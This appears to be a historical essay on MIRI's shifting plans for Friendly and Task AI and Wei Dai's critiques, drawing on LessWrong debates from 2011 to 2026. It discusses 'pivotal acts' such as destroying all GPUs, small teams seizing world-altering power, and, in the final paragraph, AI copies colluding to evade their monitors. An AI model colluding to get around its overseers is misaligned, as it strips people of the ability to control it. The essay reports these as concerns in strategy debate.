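While its researchers worked through this agenda, MIRI changed its plan for using the results. It lowered its aim from a Sovereign AI to a Task AI, admitted in 2020 that its newer research had largely failed, and in 2023 turned to persuading governments to halt development of smarter-than-human AI. Wei Dai had wanted to delay AI since at least 2011, so MIRI ended up close to his position, but mostly for different reasons. In December 2025 he reopened the debate to argue that his own reasons should have been enough in 2013.

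### A smaller machine

MIRI wanted a Task AI that was just capable enough for a "pivotal act", a job big enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. According to Arbital, a reference site with many articles by Yudkowsky, the AI might upload human minds and run them at speeds closer to its own, or prevent hostile superintelligences from arising. People could then take their time over the full problem of Friendliness.

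MIRI made this change gradually between about 2014 and 2016, and its public statements were mostly about other things. In August 2016, MIRI (2016) told supporters that it wanted to expand its research team, that Abram Demski would be joining, and that a sizable result on logical uncertainty was on the way. MIRI set out the new plan in a fundraising appeal at the end of November 2017. The appeal reasoned backwards from a good outcome. Humanity needs some technology that ends the period of acute risk, and AIs limited to particular tasks could develop it. Somebody therefore has to build a "minimal aligned AGI" with only the abilities this requires. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do. An AI is aligned if it pursues the goals its makers intend.)

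One LessWrong member, summarising MIRI's history, attributed the change to lack of time. In this account, deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had turned out to be so general that people might reach AGI by brute force, without understanding much about thought. That left too little time to make a machine that anyone could trust with the whole universe. Open Philanthropy's transcript of the 2013 strategy conversation already contains a similar prediction, that the fastest route would probably be a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow AI, very unlike a system designed for safety from the start.

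The change partly met one of Wei Dai's objections, though his reason was different. A Task AI can leave most moral questions to people, so its builders depend less on their own theory of ethics. In 2025 he granted this, but said that even a Task AI needs a decision theory and that he knew of no good task for it. One suggestion was to destroy every GPU, the type of chip that AI systems run on. He expected everyone to start building new ones the next day and the race to resume. Yudkowsky had a different task in mind, which he kept secret, but Wei Dai knew what it was and thought it had similar problems.

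Wei Dai had also long suspected that great power would distort people's judgement, and a Task AI makes that worry worse. According to Arbital's article on the subject, such a machine may tempt its users in ways that a Sovereign AI would not. The owners of a Task AI hold power for as long as they use it, while the makers of a Sovereign AI hold special power mainly while they are developing it.

In March 2016 he raised a more practical objection, that MIRI was always going to be at a disadvantage in a race because it had few resources and could only choose designs that it could predictably make Friendly, while its competitors could concentrate on capability. He had therefore opposed the institute "going into AI research at all" and would have preferred it to look for some other way to a good outcome.

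A commenter suggested that MIRI study neural networks and predict which parts of Friendliness they would make easy or hard. Wei Dai asked what MIRI would do with the answer. He argued that MIRI had built its reputation among mathematicians and decision theorists, so neural network researchers had little reason to trust its judgement, and it was unlikely to have a proof or a clear experiment to show them. He thought another organisation might do better, but he still didn't see why researchers racing to the next capability milestone would turn to the hardest safety problems.

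A smaller target helps with this only if the team is far ahead when it matters. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, recalled that people there expected a large, sudden jump in AI's abilities. After such a jump, a deliberately limited machine could still outclass everything else, even if its limits made it much less efficient. Wei Dai's objection is strong if AI improves gradually, but weaker if MIRI was right about the jump.

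### Private research and its failure

In 2017 MIRI also began new lines of research and hired software engineers for them. In November 2018 it announced that most of its results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", partly out of concern that they could help others build more capable AI. Wei Dai had raised the same concern in 2013 about MIRI's published mathematics. But he had also wanted more outside criticism, and outsiders could not look for mistakes in unpublished work.

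In December 2020 Nate Soares, MIRI's director, reported that this programme "has, at this point, largely failed". In the work that had most excited him, MIRI had tried to find new and practical foundations for AI that people could align. Its senior staff had become more pessimistic about that work, and the institute was looking for another plan. Wei Dai had worried less about the technical problem proving too hard, as Soares reported it had, than about a team that believed it had succeeded.

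### Asking governments to stop

According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI began putting policy and communications ahead of research in 2023 and would probably continue to do so. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it much better. MIRI continued some research but doubted that the work could succeed in time without a halt.

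*Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the current version of the reasoning. It argues that AI developers fall below even the standard of the engineers at Chernobyl, because nobody has a safety manual based on a thorough understanding of what happens inside an AI. In that situation, it makes no difference whether careful or careless people build superintelligence, because the AI doesn't take on the preferences of "whoever's standing closest".

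Wei Dai also wants a pause or a slowdown. If someone found a reliable way to give an AI whatever goals its makers choose, the argument on that page would lose most of its force, because it would then matter a great deal who was building the AI. Wei Dai's argument would be largely unaffected, because the makers could still choose goals based on a philosophical mistake. He wrote his 2025 post partly to make the case for a pause depend less on the technical difficulty.

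### Was the 2013 plan bad even if alignment was easy?

*Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* begins with the defence Wei Dai expected, that alignment might have proved easy and nobody in 2013 could find out without trying. He answered that the plan was bad either way, and gave five reasons.

The main one concerns "illegible" safety problems, which are too obscure for the people in charge of a launch to notice or take seriously. Suppose a small team has a design that really is safe. Its members can't tell whether the design is safe or they have missed something, because they would see no problem in either case. A sufficiently cautious team would therefore never launch, which makes the plan pointless, and a team that launched anyway would be reckless but lucky. This is the 2013 argument about high standards of proof, with the conclusion that the plan fails even when the design is sound.

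"Pointless" is a little too strong, because a team that refuses to launch could publish its design and let thousands of others examine it. But then a careless group could use the design first, and MIRI's plan depended on avoiding that.

His second reason was that MIRI would have relied on its own metaethics. He thought Yudkowsky had been too confident in his account of morality and, to a lesser degree, in his decision theory, which Yudkowsky never considered finished but was willing to draw practical conclusions from. Wei Dai objected to anyone solving such problems on a deadline in order to put the answers into an AI, particularly if most professional philosophers thought the answers were wrong.

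One reader asked what he would say to somebody who had concluded that academic philosophy was too broken for its majority view to count. The reader then largely answered the question by distinguishing confidence that almost everybody is wrong about something from confidence that you have worked out the truth yourself. A low opinion of philosophers supports only the first kind, but a team that writes its own ethics into a machine needs the second.

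Two further reasons concern power and consent, which played little part in his 2012 and 2013 arguments. If the plan had worked, a small group would at some point have had the power to alter or destroy the world. Most people would not have trusted MIRI with that power if they had known, so MIRI would have had to break widely held ethical rules. He compared this with the Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal that nobody build superintelligence without strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe.

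Finally, he blamed the plan for inspiring others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race and for making it hard for people who wanted a pause to attract attention. This is the weakest of his five criticisms. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Yudkowsky had made two separate decisions, to try to build a Friendly AI and to tell people how important superintelligence would be. Byrnes thought the second might well have brought AI closer, but he doubted that Demis Hassabis had founded DeepMind for fear that MIRI would build superintelligence first. He guessed that Hassabis more likely expected MIRI to fail to build anything powerful. Wei Dai himself had advised the institute in 2004 to publicise the dangers.

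### Did MIRI mean to build it?

In the first version of the post, Wei Dai wrote that MIRI's plan was "to build a Friendly AI to take over the world". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected. He said he had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, and that in that time they had mainly wanted to make technical progress, build up a public field of research and help important decision-makers think more sanely. He knew less about the years of confidential research and acknowledged that the plan might have been different then. Wei Dai temporarily withdrew the post to look for evidence and changed the phrase to "world-altering Friendly AI".

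The evidence from the early years supports Wei Dai. In a video that was online by 2011, Yudkowsky said his job was to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build one. He explained that someone had to do it, and "'Someone' is us". By 2013 he no longer insisted that it happen at MIRI, as long as it was done by a project run by sufficiently worried people.

The later years are harder to judge. Taylor remembered people at MIRI discussing possible pivotal acts. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, others told her it had to be something much bigger. She thought MIRI was at least encouraging others to consider such acts, but was unsure how far it intended to carry one out itself. Habryka saw an enormous difference between trying to take over the world and advising people on how to use a very powerful AI that they were going to build anyway. The 2017 appeal fits both his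 reading and Wei Dai's, because the "strategically adequate project" it mentioned could have been somebody else's.

Wei Dai replied that his post was mostly about a debate from before Habryka's time. He believed that a plan for a Task AI had lasted well beyond that debate, and guessed that people at MIRI had differing intentions. Dai thought Yudkowsky was the most eager to help build something world-altering and also had the most influence.

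### The defence that MIRI stopped

Habryka also thought events had confirmed Carl Shulman's old prediction that a well-chosen team would abandon any design it could not show to be safe. MIRI did confidential research, perhaps in the hope of building an aligned AI, saw that it would not work, and changed course. After rereading the old threads, Habryka accepted that there had been a real debate about strategy and that Wei Dai deserved some credit for his side of it. He did not think the debate reflected badly on Yudkowsky, who had always said that other approaches might turn out better.

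A commenter who had spent years working towards a Task AI similarly argued that a team can try to solve the problem without being overconfident, use the solution if it finds one, and build nothing if it doesn't. The commenter would probably want the team to go ahead if it had a real solution, had checked it three or four times, and had found a sane and moral way to govern its use.

Wei Dai asked whether anyone had written down what a sane and moral process would be, and doubted that one was compatible with speed and secrecy. He also didn't trust the checking of the design, for reasons he had earlier drawn from cryptography. He would have been more comfortable if thousands of world-class researchers had examined it over years or decades, in institutions designed to counter human biases. He thought it lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas had been far from working, because if they had almost worked,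 MIRI "had a high chance of destroying the world".

The commenter thought this argument proved too much, because an expert can know that a system is secure against certain attacks even though many amateurs are wrongly confident in their own ciphers. The commenter agreed that Yudkowsky had been somewhat overconfident about finding solutions, but saw no sign that he would have mistaken a wrong solution for a right one. Wei Dai thought Yudkowsky's earlier willingness to solve all the philosophy alone suggested that he would have launched without anyone of similar ability to check his work.

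MIRI's record is good evidence that it could give up a line of research that was visibly failing. Whether any such team could do this was one of the doubts Wei Dai had raised in 2012. The record is much weaker evidence of what MIRI would have done with a design that seemed to work but contained an unnoticed mistake, because MIRI never had a design that seemed to work.

### Smarter people first

Byrnes objected more generally that listing the plan's faults did not answer the case for it, which he had always understood to be that the plan was very bad and every other plan was worse. He thought Wei Dai needed to compare it with an alternative. Byrnes estimated that about a quarter of what he wrote was devil's advocacy.

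Wei Dai's alternative was still his 2011 plan to raise more geniuses and delay AI until they grew up. Byrnes replied that today's geniuses mostly don't work on Friendly AI and, if anything, have done more to advance unfriendly AI. He argued that more geniuses would speed up research on both, so the world would reach the same place sooner.

He considered several ways to avoid this conclusion. Perhaps only people in a narrow range of intelligence can build dangerous AI without seeing the danger, and the new geniuses would be above that range. But among the people he knew, intelligence seemed largely unrelated to how well they understood the risk. A few thousand geniuses would also not necessarily end up in charge, since millions of people are already cleverer than those who run countries and companies. Parents might select embryos for a truth-seeking personality as well, but the science for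 that does not exist yet, and he saw no reason to expect parents to choose it more often than the ambition of a technology executive.

These are good objections to producing geniuses alone, but Wei Dai also proposed a delay. A child conceived by embryo selection in 2011 would turn 25 in about 2037, so without a long delay the new researchers would have come too late to matter either way. The delay was therefore the more important half of the plan, and the harder one. Byrnes thought it was hopeless. In his view, superintelligence depends more on ideas than on large amounts of computing power, and people are already developing the ideas, so somebody will eventually build it. He thought even an international laboratory modelled on CERN would use disputed ethics, overlook obscure dangers and put a few people in a position to seize power. He expected it to do no better than MIRI would have done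 in 2010, and probably much worse.

If Byrnes is right that nobody can stop AI for long, four of Wei Dai's five reasons apply to whoever builds it, not just to MIRI. If governments can stop it, as MIRI now hopes, those four reasons are arguments against anyone trying to build it.

Wei Dai also wondered why so few people had taken up the idea of enhancing human intelligence first. In 2011 Justin Shovelain circulated a document arguing for it, and most of the roughly two dozen people he showed it to agreed or nearly agreed. Wei Dai left the cause to him and never found out what became of it. He suspected that Yudkowsky's optimism about Friendly AI had discouraged people, but he had no direct evidence. The commenter who had worked towards a Task AI offered another explanation. In several recent conversations about funding such work, people had replied that surely MIRI was already doing it.

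### The retrospective of 2026

The argument started again in 2026 under *What just happened?*, a history of the field by Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Ngo described how researchers had gradually stopped treating alignment as a deep scientific problem and turned to improving existing systems and seeking influence, which helped speed up the technology they feared. A later post, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, quotes his list of current strategies that he thought would repeat old mistakes. One of those strategies is trying to make the US government take AGI much more seriously, which is close to what MIRI now does.

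Ngo had called the early rationalist community, the circle around LessWrong, "a beacon of intellectual clarity". Wei Dai objected that the community's plans had included building a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team and perhaps one philosopher. He thought Ngo gave too little weight to how bad people in general, and MIRI in particular, are at strategy and philosophy. He wrote that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been funding an attempt to build such an AI in this way.

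Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had such a plan in 2016. Wei Dai cited the 2013 plan and the lack of a clear retraction until much later. He added that some time after 2016, Taylor had told him MIRI was recruiting people for a serious push towards AGI, and he thought she had hoped he would speak out against it. He acknowledged that by 2016 the aim was already shifting to a Task AI. Another reader doubted the claim because Yudkowsky had said in an interview that he did his "crying in 2015", which the reader took to mean that Yudkowsky had already lost hope of solving alignment in time. Wei Dai's evidence shows that MIRI might still have tried to build something in 2016, but the self-improving Friendly AI he described belongs to the earlier plan.

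Ngo's main defence was that MIRI's plan "failed gracefully". He argued that its failure did little damage because MIRI began by trying to understand agents instead of spending money and computing power on systems that nobody understood. Success would have given its researchers a far better understanding of agency and left them much less confused about strategy, just as expected utility theory changed how people think about decisions. Wei Dai had reason to doubt that success would have helped this much, since he had argued in 2018 that even a finished agenda would not make an AI competent at philosophy. Ngo also thought Wei Dai's criticism was close to a scepticism that could be used against anyone. Wei Dai replied that such scepticism had led him to question MIRI's plans when most of LessWrong supported them, and that he used it only to decide where to look for specific mistakes.

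### Yudkowsky's lasting influence

In a separate post, Wei Dai listed three of Yudkowsky's ideas that he thought had harmed the field and were still harming it. The first was that the main plan should be a race to build a Friendly AI before someone builds an unfriendly one. The second was that metaethics is solved, and that researchers can put off the question of values but must solve decision theory. The third was that academic philosophers are bad at their jobs but philosophical problems are not very hard, so AI researchers can solve them along the way.

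Wei Dai had opposed the first from the start and the other two less firmly. He admitted that he might not have argued hard enough because he had benefited from them. They made his own interest in decision theory seem centrally important and gave him a community that took his ideas seriously. By then Yudkowsky was himself working hard against the first. On the third, Wei Dai compared AI companies that employ no professional philosophers to a company trying to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. The only professional philosopher he knew of at an AI company was Amanda Askell at Anthropic.

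Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, strongly disagreed. She thought people should try to ban unfriendly AI and also solve alignment as fast as possible, because even a very successful ban only delays the problem. By "racing" she meant working quickly, not beating others. She thought philosophers had failed because they lacked the right tools, which theoretical computer science now supplied. She warned that a researcher who demands unassailable foundations for every new idea will never make progress. Another commenter replied that the need for a Friendly AI doesn't make building one the main plan, and that OpenAI had made this mistake when it went from wanting AGI to benefit everybody to wanting to build it itself.

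Wei Dai has also called it a fluke that decision theory became so important in AI safety. Before Wei Dai published UDT, Yudkowsky had held back his own theory and asked people at the institute to work it out as a test of research ability. None of them got very close. Outside Yudkowsky's influence, Wei Dai saw little interest in decision theory among AI companies or in UDT among academic philosophers. One respondent doubted that it was a fluke, arguing that such questions become fairly obvious once people think about digital minds, and said that safety researchers at the leading companies do discuss them. The respondent's examples were about whether copies of an AI would collude to get around the people monitoring them, which Wei Dai thought was a much narrower concern than the one he and Yudkowsky had started with.
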